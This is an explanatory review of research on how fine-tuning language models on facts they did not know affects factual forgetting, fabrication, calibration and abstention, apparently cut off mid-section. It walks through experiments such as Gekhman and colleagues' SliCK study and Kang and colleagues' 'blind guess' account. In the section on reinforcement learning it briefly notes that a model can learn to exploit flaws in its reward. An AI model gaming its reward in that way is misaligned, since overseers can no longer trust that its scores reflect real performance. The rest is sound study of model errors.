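# How fine-tuning on new facts and domain data affects hallucination, calibration and abstention in language models

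## What fine-tuning does and which errors are at issue

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, after its initial training on a very large body of text. Developers fine-tune models to make them follow instructions, keep to a format or work in a specialist field such as medicine. Fine-tuning can also cause a model to get facts wrong that it used to get right, or to invent an answer when it should decline to answer. The model's confidence may also stop matching its accuracy. Controlled experiments have shown some of this damage fairly clearly, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

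### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Pretraining sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities. It runs through an enormous corpus, repeatedly adjusting the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text and will usually answer a question if the prompt first gives a few other questions with their answers.

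Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to pairs of prompts and target responses. For example, a firm that makes garden sprayers might want a model to answer its customers, and so write 5,000 questions and answers about its catalogue, including "What is the tank size of the Corvane 300?" with the target "Twelve litres". Training then makes the tokens of each target more probable after its prompt.

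Training minimises the next-token loss, which is large where the model gave the target token a low probability and small where it gave a high one. The loss does not measure whether the model had any grounds for the answer. If the model can already produce the target fact, the loss starts small and the weights change little. The Corvane 300 does not appear in the base model's training data, so the loss on "Twelve litres" starts large and falls only as the weights change until the model produces that answer. "I don't know" would be the right response from a model that lacks the fact, but the loss treats it like any other wrong answer unless the fine-tuning data gives it as the target.

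New facts can also enter the data unintentionally. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that human annotators or other language models write most target responses. Those responses may contain facts that the base model never learned.

The firm can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This takes much less computing than training every weight. The model can still lose some of what it knew, because the added weights affect every answer, including answers to questions unrelated to sprayers.

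### What counts as knowing a fact

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without documents or a search tool. The usual test is closed-book question answering, a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). That study fine-tuned models of up to about 11 billion parameters to answer factual questions from the question alone, so correct answers had to come from the weights.

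Experiments on fine-tuning also need to sort facts into known and unknown before training, which they do by asking the base model the same question many times. Gekhman and colleagues count a fact as known if the right answer ever turns up, and as unknown if it never does. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) count a fact as known only if the model gets it right consistently, and they drop facts it gets right only some of the time. For the sprayer firm, nearly the whole catalogue is unknown, and we can assume the capital of Mongolia is known.

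A model can fail this behavioural test even when the fact is stored in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate storage from recall in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. With this reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly.

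When a fine-tuned model misnames a capital, it may have lost the fact or only become worse at recalling it. Gekhman and colleagues treat the two cases together, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss they measure could be damaged recall. The difference matters for repair because better prompting might recover a fact that is still stored, whereas an erased fact has to be taught again.

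### Four faults in one model

Suppose the sprayer firm has finished training its model and asks it two questions. The first is about the capital of Mongolia, which the model named correctly before this training. The second is about the tank size of the Corvane 900, a product that does not exist.

A model shows factual forgetting when, after fine-tuning, it gives a wrong answer to a question that it answered correctly before. An example is a model that named Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia before fine-tuning and names Darkhan, a smaller Mongolian city, afterwards. Identifying the error as forgetting requires having asked the same question before fine-tuning, because the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model used to answer correctly.

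If the model answers "Fifteen litres" to the question about the Corvane 900, that is fabrication, meaning that it invents an answer it never knew. It has not lost any knowledge. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, test for this by making up natural-sounding names for animals, medicines, businesses and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and counting any details a model supplies about them as an error. Fabrication happens with real subjects too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

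Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. Before the firm trained it, a chat model might have replied that it had no record of a Corvane 900. If it now gives a tank size, it has lost abstention. Lost abstention overlaps with fabrication, but it refers to a change in the model rather than to a particular answer. A base model that never declined to answer can therefore fabricate without having lost abstention.

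More abstention isn't always better, either. Bang and colleagues asked 13 instruction-tuned models 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 83% of them and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only 14%. Their figures work out to wrong answers on about 8% of all the questions for the Llama model and about 73% for the Qwen model. But the Qwen model also gave more right answers, 13% against 9%, so it would score higher on accuracy alone. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". A fine-tuned model that starts declining the question about Mongolia would lose accuracy on such a test, and a reader who saw only the score could mistake the abstention for forgetting.

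Poor calibration is the hardest of these faults to detect, because no single answer shows it. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is correct about 80% of the time. Poor calibration and factual forgetting can each occur without the other. If the firm's model forgot half its capitals but its confidence in those answers fell to match, it would still be well calibrated. It could also remember every capital and become badly calibrated by giving 99% confidence to everything it says about sprayers.

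A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that reports 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all get the same score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish calibration from ranking, the ability of a confidence score to put right answers above wrong ones. Abstention depends on both. A rule such as "decline below 70%" works only if low-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong and answers given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

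### One word for different errors

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several of these things. Broadly, it means a fluent statement that is factually false, which includes both the wrong capital and the imaginary tank. Individual studies often use a narrower definition, or one that only partly overlaps with the broad one.

Gekhman and colleagues say that "hallucination" has no settled definition in their field, and limit it to failures on questions that the model could answer after pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues do the same. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) looks at the opposite case, a model's answers to queries beyond its knowledge. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input, regardless of what is true. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 does not hallucinate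 when it says that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. Its answer is out of date, which they treat as a separate problem of factuality.

| Work | What it counts as hallucination | "Darkhan", after a right answer before | A tank size for the Corvane 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues; Kaplan and colleagues | Failure on a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning | Counts | Does not count |
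| *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* | False answers to unfamiliar queries | Does not count | Counts |
| Bang and colleagues | Output inconsistent with the training data or the input | Counts | Counts |
| Kalai and colleagues | Plausible falsehoods | Counts | Counts |

Results can therefore look more opposed than they are. If the firm retrained its model to decline any product name not in the catalogue, hallucination would fall sharply by the measure in the second row but might not change by the measure in the first, and both reports would be accurate. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about the field as a whole, asking what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% measures. They propose that every study state what it takes as the truth and which source it follows when sources conflict.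 For fine-tuning studies, it would help almost as much to state whether the model knew the answer beforehand.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Calibration has a similar trouble, because a model's confidence is not one number that everybody reads in the same way.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is token probability, the probability the model assigned to the tokens in its own answer. Measuring it takes a single run but requires access to the probabilities, which are not available for some commercial models. Token probability also reflects confidence in a wording as much as in a fact. If the model splits its probability between "Ulaanbaatar" and the older spelling "Ulan Bator", each answer looks uncertain even though the model is confident about the city.

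The confidence score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers of five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and changed only the prompt before them when measuring token probabilities. The average score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which took the models from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning should therefore use the same prompt.

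Another measure of confidence is agreement among repeated samples. One asks the question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often each answer recurs. The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 all differ, which is a good warning sign. This method works without access to the model's probabilities, but it takes ten runs instead of one and requires a way to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. It also assumes that answers which recur are more likely to be right, and *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) studies an assumption of this kind. Fine-tuning could plausibly make the assumption false. If most sprayers in the catalogue hold twelve litres, the model may answer "Twelve litres" for the Corvane 900 all ten times, even if that is wrong.

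The easiest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for an answer and the probability that it is correct. Any chat model can state a probability, but it is less clear what that number reflects. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, report a suspicion that models copy the way people express confidence in the training text, where stated confidence tends to be high. Still, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a stated probability can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models tuned on human feedback, because that tuning may make the token probabilities less well calibrated.

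These confidence signals can differ for the same answers, and which one is better calibrated can depend on the prompt. When Kim and Kang changed the prompt for reading token probabilities, the better-calibrated score switched between token probability and stated percentage in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset. A finding that fine-tuning made confidence less reliable therefore applies only to the signal measured, and the others may not have changed in the same way.

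### The questions in dispute

Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew, and Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the result on other models. Researchers disagree about why. One view is that training a model on answers that have no basis in its existing knowledge teaches it to guess. Kaplan and colleagues think instead that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points to weakened attention to the key name in the question. The cause matters to the firm because, if it is interference, training on a catalogue of products whose names look nothing like place names should leave the model's answers about Mongolia fairly accurate, whereas the names should make little difference if the model has learned to guess.

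It is also unclear how far the harm carries over to real data. The controlled experiments train a model on short, isolated facts, often half of them unknown to it, until it has learned them. Real instruction sets and medical or commercial data mix facts with style and procedure, and a developer may stop training well before the model has learned every example.

Early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out questions peaks, protects old knowledge partly because the model has not yet learned most of the new facts. It is therefore of little use to a firm that wants the model to learn its tank sizes. Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation as a way to teach a model new facts without damaging its old knowledge. This method adds a penalty for moving away from the outputs of an earlier copy of the same model. They tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

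## The controlled experiment on facts a model did not know

Researchers had often conjectured that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know would encourage it to hallucinate. This is hard to test on ordinary data. If a model makes more mistakes after fine-tuning on medical records, the cause could be the new facts, the change of style, the amount of training or errors in the records. In an experiment that many later studies build on, Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of training facts that the model did not already know and held everything else as constant as they could.

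Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in a family of Google language models, as a base model. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset introduced in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). The dataset draws on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object. It covers 24 common relations and uses templates to turn triplets into questions, so a triplet linking Paris to France becomes "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". Gekhman and colleagues trained on 12 relations, ranging from geography to biography and authorship, and set 7 more aside for a separate test.

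They also considered inventing facts, which would certainly have been new to the model, but worried that invented facts might behave differently from real ones. So they used real facts, and first had to find out which ones PaLM 2-S knew.

### How the researchers sorted the facts

The sorting method is called SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. Each prompt began with four other answered questions about the same relation. For example, "Where is Benedict located?" followed four questions of the form "Where is X located?", each with its answer.

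The researchers took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers from each prompt. In a greedy answer, the model picks the most probable token at every step, while in a sampled answer it picks tokens partly at random. The examples in a prompt can change the answer, so they repeated this with ten random sets of examples, which gave 10 greedy answers and 160 sampled ones per question. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

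They then put each fact in one of four categories. The examples below are theirs, and the last column gives each category's share of EntityQuestions for PaLM 2-S.

| Category | Rule | Example question | Right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | 23% |
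| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer of either kind is right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | 36% |

When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model gave some greedy answers that named Belmopan, the national capital, instead of Punta Gorda. For Scott McGrew's occupation, its greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and the correct answer, "journalist", appeared only among the sampled ones. The category containing questions like the one about McGrew probably includes some lucky guesses, because the number of common occupations is limited and the model had 160 tries.

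The Unknown category also has problems. For Benedict, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, all wrong. Several American towns have that name, though, and even "Minnesota", the state that contains Hubbard County, would have failed the exact match. Exact matching probably did not distort the overall results much. Exact-match accuracy correlated strongly with a more forgiving score based on shared words, and when Gekhman and colleagues checked a sample of rejected answers by hand, most were wrong.

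A fact can also be in the weights even if the right answer never turns up in 170 attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each question from three open models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers using the models' internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning brings out many stored facts also suggests that SliCK may miss some, since it has the model give a short answer straight away.

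The model therefore probably stored some of the Unknown facts but could not recall them. This is a limited problem for the experiment, because fine-tuning rarely enabled the model to recall them either. When Gekhman and colleagues trained on one category at a time, the models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

### The training sets and the measure

Each training set had 6,142 questions, and the share of Unknown facts varied from 0 to 100 percent. Because the size was fixed, a set with more Unknown facts had fewer known ones. So if accuracy falls as the Unknown share rises, the Unknown facts may be harmful, or they may just be replacing more useful examples.

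To tell these apart, the researchers also trained on a filtered copy of each set, which left out the Unknown facts without replacing them. A half-Unknown set, for example, shrank to 3,071 questions. If Unknown facts only take the place of other facts, models trained on the full set and on its filtered copy should be equally accurate.

The researchers compared early stopping, after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set), with training for 50 epochs. By 50 epochs, the model answered every training question correctly, which they call convergence.

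The experiment used accuracy on closed-book test questions as a stand-in for hallucination. The answers were not in the fine-tuning data, so if accuracy falls, the model is failing on facts it could have produced.

Test accuracy is a reasonable measure of factual forgetting. A model trained only on answers will answer every question, so each right answer it loses becomes a wrong one. But test accuracy is almost no help in measuring fabrication, because an invented location for an unfamiliar town is wrong both before and after fine-tuning. Unknown questions also keep every score low. HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts together make up only 47% of the dataset, so a test accuracy of 43% is fairly close to the best one could expect.

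### The damage comes late

Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, regardless of how long training lasted. The fall was steeper with longer training, so the accuracy gap between early stopping and convergence widened steadily as that share grew.

At early stopping, models trained on the full sets scored almost the same as those trained on the filtered copies, so the Unknown facts had done almost no harm by then. At convergence, the models trained on the full sets were clearly worse, by a margin proportional to the share of Unknown facts. Scores for the models trained on filtered copies fell very little between the two points. Long training therefore did little harm by itself, and removing the Unknown facts prevented most of the late loss.

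The effect of the Unknown facts was near-neutral at early stopping, in that removing them brought no gain, but Known facts in their place would have been more useful. A model trained entirely on Unknown facts reached 37.5% at early stopping, while one trained on the dataset's natural mix of categories reached 43.5%.

The delay occurs because the model learns Unknown examples more slowly than known ones. In every mixture, when accuracy on the development questions peaked, the model could answer most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Unknown facts presumably take longer because the model has to memorise each one separately, whereas the known examples mostly teach it to give a short answer from what it can already recall. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches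 them to use it better.

Like early stopping, filtering is a poor fit for anyone who wants the model to learn new facts. The sprayer firm from the previous section would have to remove nearly its whole catalogue from the training data. Filtering suits a developer who only wants to teach a format or a style of answering, and who is able to test the base model on every example first.

### The regression, with numbers

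To estimate how much harm each Unknown fact does, the researchers recorded test accuracy after every epoch of the training runs. They also counted how many known and Unknown training examples the model had fitted by then, meaning that it now answered them correctly. They then fitted a linear regression:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Accuracy is in per cent. K is the number of fitted known examples divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same for fitted Unknown examples. K and U can therefore each be at most 0.5 when half the training set is known and half is Unknown.

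If a model trained on such a set has fitted all the known examples and none of the Unknown ones, which is a slightly idealised version of early stopping, its predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%. If training continues until the model has fitted the Unknown half too, the prediction drops by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points, to 36.4%. This loss is larger than the 3.7 points gained by fitting the known half.

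The measured accuracy for the half-and-half set was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. This drop of 4.2 points, or about a tenth of the model's correct answers, almost exactly matches the predicted drop, although both predicted accuracies are about 2.4 points too low.

The regression accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, a close fit for such a simple formula. By itself, this would be weak evidence of cause and effect, because successive epochs of one training run are not independent observations. The number of fitted Unknown examples also rises with training time, so any other harm from longer training would look like an effect of Unknown facts. The models trained on the filtered copies rule out this explanation, because they trained for just as long and their accuracy barely declined.

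The formula is also less accurate at the extremes. For a set of only Unknown facts, it predicts 28.6% at convergence, but the measured figure was 25.8%. And it uses only the overall Unknown share, whereas *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* found that when all facts of one type are unknown, they do more harm than that share would suggest.

### Which known facts to train on

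The regression also treats all known facts alike, although they differed a good deal. Gekhman and colleagues trained separate models on each category alone and on the natural mix. The table below shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly. The last two columns cover only HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model always answered correctly with greedy decoding, so any loss there is mostly factual forgetting.

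| Training set | All questions, early stopping | All questions, convergence | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

The model trained to convergence on Unknown facts alone got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, even though PaLM 2-S had produced those facts every time before fine-tuning. This damage is severe, and the overall fall in accuracy from 37.5% to 25.8% understates it because that average includes many questions the model could never answer.

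With the natural mix, the HighlyKnown score fell by only 2.5 points, even though about a third of that mix was Unknown. The drop was larger for facts the model recalled less reliably, with accuracy on MaybeKnown questions falling from 67.6% to 61.7%. How much a model forgets thus depends heavily on what else is in the training data and how firmly it already knew the fact.

Long training on WeaklyKnown facts also did damage, lowering the HighlyKnown score from 95.0% to 73.5%. SliCK counts these facts as known, but the model's greedy answer to them is always wrong, so training has to replace its preferred answer, much as it does for an Unknown fact. A developer who filters out only the Unknown category would keep these examples.

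Training on MaybeKnown facts gave higher accuracy at early stopping (43.6%) than training on HighlyKnown facts (40.5%), which the researchers did not expect because the model knows HighlyKnown facts best. The two models did about equally well on HighlyKnown questions. The difference came mostly from MaybeKnown questions, where accuracy was 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown facts and 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones. Training on facts that the model recalls only some of the time seems to help it recall similar facts, while training on facts it already gets right every time teaches it little except the format.

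Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found the same pattern in Llama models. They sorted EntityQuestions facts into five bands by how often the base model completed them correctly, then fine-tuned on 1,920 examples from one band at a time. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on facts it had got right between a quarter and half of the time led to an accuracy of 57.5%, compared with 53.9% for the best-known facts and 45.5% for facts it had never got right. The order was the same for Llama 3 70B and PaLM 2-S. The Llama scores give equal weight to each band of test questions, so they aren't comparable with those for PaLM 2-S.

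### Kinds of question absent from training

So far the test questions had covered the same 12 relations as the training data, so a model that learned thousands of new locations might have become worse only at questions about locations. Gekhman and colleagues checked this with the 7 relations they had set aside.

The damage carried over, though in a milder form. The largest drop was about 6 points on these questions, compared with about 14 points on questions about the trained relations. A second regression gave

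accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × K − 3.0 × U

which accounts for 95% of the variation. For the half-and-half set, learning the Unknown half now costs 1.5 points instead of 4.2. Learning where unfamiliar places are can thus make a model worse at naming the founder of a company.

Gekhman and colleagues take this as support for the view that the model learns a general behaviour of giving answers with no basis in what it knows. The result shows that the harm extends beyond the relation in the training data. It is weaker evidence for harm to everything a model knows, because all 19 relations come from the same database and produce short, similar questions about named people, places and works. The experiment did not test tasks such as arithmetic or explaining how a pump works.

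### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

In a further test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the target answer to each Unknown question in the half-and-half training set with "I don't know".

At early stopping, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. This figure looks far better than the 43.0% from ordinary training, but the two have different denominators, since the ordinary model answered everything. Multiplying the percentages makes them comparable:

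| Out of 100 test questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary targets | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for Unknown facts | 36 | 22 | 41 |

The second row adds up to 99 because of rounding. The relabelled model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and about 7 fewer right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the model is used. A quiz player would be worse off, but the sprayer firm would surely prefer a model that sometimes declines to answer over one that makes up tank sizes.

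Longer training did not reduce the relabelled model's accuracy on the questions it answered, which was still 61.8% at convergence, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on ordinary targets. Both models saw the same questions, so unfamiliar questions can't be harmful in themselves, and the damage must have to do with learning the unfamiliar answers. But the relabelled model neither practised giving answers it had no basis for nor stored thousands of new facts, and the experiment does not show which of these differences protected it.

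### Other models and longer answers

All these results come from one model. In 2026, Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the main effect on Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B) and Llama 3.1 8B, though Gekhman was a co-author and the design was largely the same.

Ye and colleagues, a separate team, studied five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the test questions it knew best, Llama 3 8B scored 93.2% after training on the best-known facts and 83.5% after training on facts it had never got right. The gap was larger for Llama 3 70B, which scored 89.8% and 72.1%. Facts were sorted separately for each model, so the two gaps come from somewhat different questions, but they give no sign that a larger model is safer.

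Their results also make early stopping look less dependable. The damage to PaLM 2-S mostly came after 5 to 10 epochs, but these models lost accuracy within a single epoch when trained on more examples. Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples for every band of facts, and Llama 3 8B scored 8.9 points lower with 1,920 examples of never-known facts than with 240. A developer who trains for one epoch therefore can't assume that the model has avoided the harm, and would do better to measure accuracy on held-out known facts during training.

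The experiment is also limited to short answers. In EntityQuestions a right answer is usually a single name or phrase, which makes it easy to label a fact as known or Unknown and to grade the model's answer. A biography or product description contains many claims, and the model chooses which to include, so it could avoid errors by leaving out what it is unsure of. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the effect extends to such text. It varied the share of known claims in real instruction data for Qwen 3 4B, and the model's long answers were most accurate when it had trained only on claims it already knew.

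## The view that fine-tuning teaches a model to guess

The view that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess is older than Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. It fits well with the finding that "I don't know" labels protected PaLM 2-S. Kaplan and colleagues call it the behavioural account, though they favour a different explanation.

### Imitating someone who knows more

Leo Gao made an early version of the argument in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning trains a model to make a human demonstrator's actions as probable as possible, and supervised fine-tuning is a form of it in which the actions are written answers. Gao's concern was that the demonstrator may know things the model doesn't.

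Suppose the sprayer firm's copywriter has a data sheet for every product and writes "Twelve litres" without hedging because the sheet gives that number. The model has to imitate the copywriter without seeing the sheet. Gao describes what it then does with a standard rule of probability:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is what the copywriter writes, and h is the information that only the copywriter has. A model that follows this rule in effect picks a value of h at random, using the probability it assigns to each value, and then writes as if that value were on the sheet. A model that gives twelve litres a 50% chance would answer "Twelve litres" half the time, in the copywriter's confident tone.

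"Miscalibrated" here describes the text of the answers, which is a slightly unusual use of the word. The text is overconfident because every answer reads as if somebody had checked it. The model's probabilities may still be accurate, since half the sprayers may really hold twelve litres. Gao also points out that nothing in the answer shows that information was missing. Gao expected even superhuman models to have the problem, because imitation gives a model no incentive to match its confidence to its knowledge.

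The mismatch can also occur when the model is more capable than its demonstrator. For example, a model that is better at mental arithmetic will still use a calculator as often as the demonstrator did.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to factual questions in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, Schulman described a model's knowledge as a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns this graph into answers. If the model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training it on a question about the film's genre only teaches it to output what it knows. But if it has never learned that the Han Solo spin-off film is called *Solo*, training it on that answer teaches it to answer without knowing. Both training answers are correct, so checking the data for errors would not reveal the problem.

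Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more often, because they know less than ChatGPT does.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and was more explicit about its scope. The argument applies when a model must answer from its own knowledge, not when it summarises a text or writes a story. When trained on an answer it doesn't know, a model might memorise that one answer, which Goldberg thought harmless but not much use. Or it might learn to make things up on other questions too, which Goldberg summarised by saying that supervised training "teaches the model to lie".

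### The argument in premises

The argument that emerges from these three sources has four premises:

1. Some target responses in the fine-tuning data state facts.
2. The base model lacks some of these facts, and the people who write the targets can't easily tell which.
3. Training makes the target more probable anyway, at the expense of every other response, including "I don't know".
4. If the model learns anything from these examples that carries over to new questions, it is to give an answer that its knowledge does not support.

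It follows that the fine-tuned model will tend to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The first three premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is less certain, because the model might mostly memorise the individual answers, or might learn to guess only about sprayers. Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage spread to relations absent from the training data, which gives the fourth premise some support.

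The same reasoning applies in reverse to "I don't know". Suppose an annotator can't name the capital of Mongolia and writes "I don't know" as the target, although the base model could have answered. Training then makes the model more likely to decline this question and others that it can answer. Goldberg saw this risk in training one model on another's outputs. The student would learn to make up answers by training on ones that only its teacher knew, and might also learn to decline questions that it could answer but its teacher couldn't.

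All three thought that reinforcement learning could help, and Goldberg thought it was required. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score, or reward, for each one. Invented answers are usually wrong, so a model that keeps inventing them gets lower rewards. Gao made the same point about overconfidence in general, but warned that a model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

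Goldberg's argument rested mostly on intuition at this stage, and some readers of the note were unconvinced. One objected that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, supervised fine-tuning had made models hallucinate less than the base models, and asked for experiments. Another suspected that the argument holds only if fine-tuning leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged. If training changes all the weights, the model might learn the new fact, as it does in pretraining.

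### The blind guess

Katie Kang, Eric Wallace and colleagues ran such experiments in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (released in 2024, published in 2025). Most of their results come from fine-tuning the base model Llama 2 7B with LoRA.

Their hypothesis starts from the fact that familiar examples are easier to learn, because pretraining has already linked the question to its answer. Unfamiliar examples have no such link. The model can still lower its loss on them, without learning any particular answer, by finding the one response pattern that does best across all of them. Kang and colleagues call this the "blind guess" and define it as

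P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, L is the training loss, and sᵢ is the target or the reward function for example i. P is a probability distribution over responses that must be the same for every question, so the blind guess depends on the training data but not on the question.

In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess gives each target a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If half the sprayers in the catalogue hold twelve litres, 30% hold fifteen and 20% hold eight, the best guess that ignores the product's name gives those answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Gao's copywriter formula gives the same result if the model can use only the catalogue's averages.

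Kang and colleagues predicted that a model learns the blind guess from unfamiliar training examples and falls back on it when a new question is unfamiliar. They tested this by changing the targets or rewards on the unfamiliar examples and comparing the resulting models.

### Skewed letters and misplaced labels

The first test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. One model was trained on data in which the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. A second model's data had the same even spread for familiar questions, but the target for every unfamiliar question was B or C, half the time each. On those unfamiliar questions, a model that gives all four letters equal probability has an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, while one that splits its probability equally between B and C has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The second model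 can therefore halve its loss on these questions without knowing any of the answers.

Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. The researchers plotted the questions separately by correct letter, and the second model's predictions moved towards B and C even when the right answer was A or D. The model very likely learned this from the unfamiliar training examples.

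The second test used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and compared three ways of labelling the same data. A model trained on the correct answer to every question answered most familiar test questions correctly, but gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. Another model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, did about as well on familiar ones but declined to answer more often as the questions became less familiar.

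The third model trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but placed at random. It declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at the same rate. The number of labels therefore matters less than whether they are on questions the model can't answer. This result also supports the argument about withholding, because some of the random labels fell on questions the base model could answer, and the fine-tuned model declined such questions too.

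The success of the second model is a problem for Goldberg's claim that supervised training can't teach a model when to abstain. Goldberg assumed that nobody knows what the model knows, but Kang and colleagues estimated it by asking the base model each trivia question 12 times, and the estimate was good enough to make the labels useful. They found the same pattern on TriviaQA with another base model, Mistral 7B.

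Kang and colleagues used a loose threshold for "unfamiliar", though. A trivia question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of the base model's 12 answers were wrong, so the model might still have answered it correctly up to five times. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Gekhman and colleagues would have classed many of these facts as known. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and does not establish how a model behaves on partly familiar ones.

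### What the reward has to pay for

Kang and colleagues also tested the remedy Schulman and Goldberg had proposed. They trained models with reinforcement learning on the same two datasets and let them abstain, either by picking a fifth option, E, or by answering "I don't know". A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining earned −3 under one reward scheme and 0 under the other.

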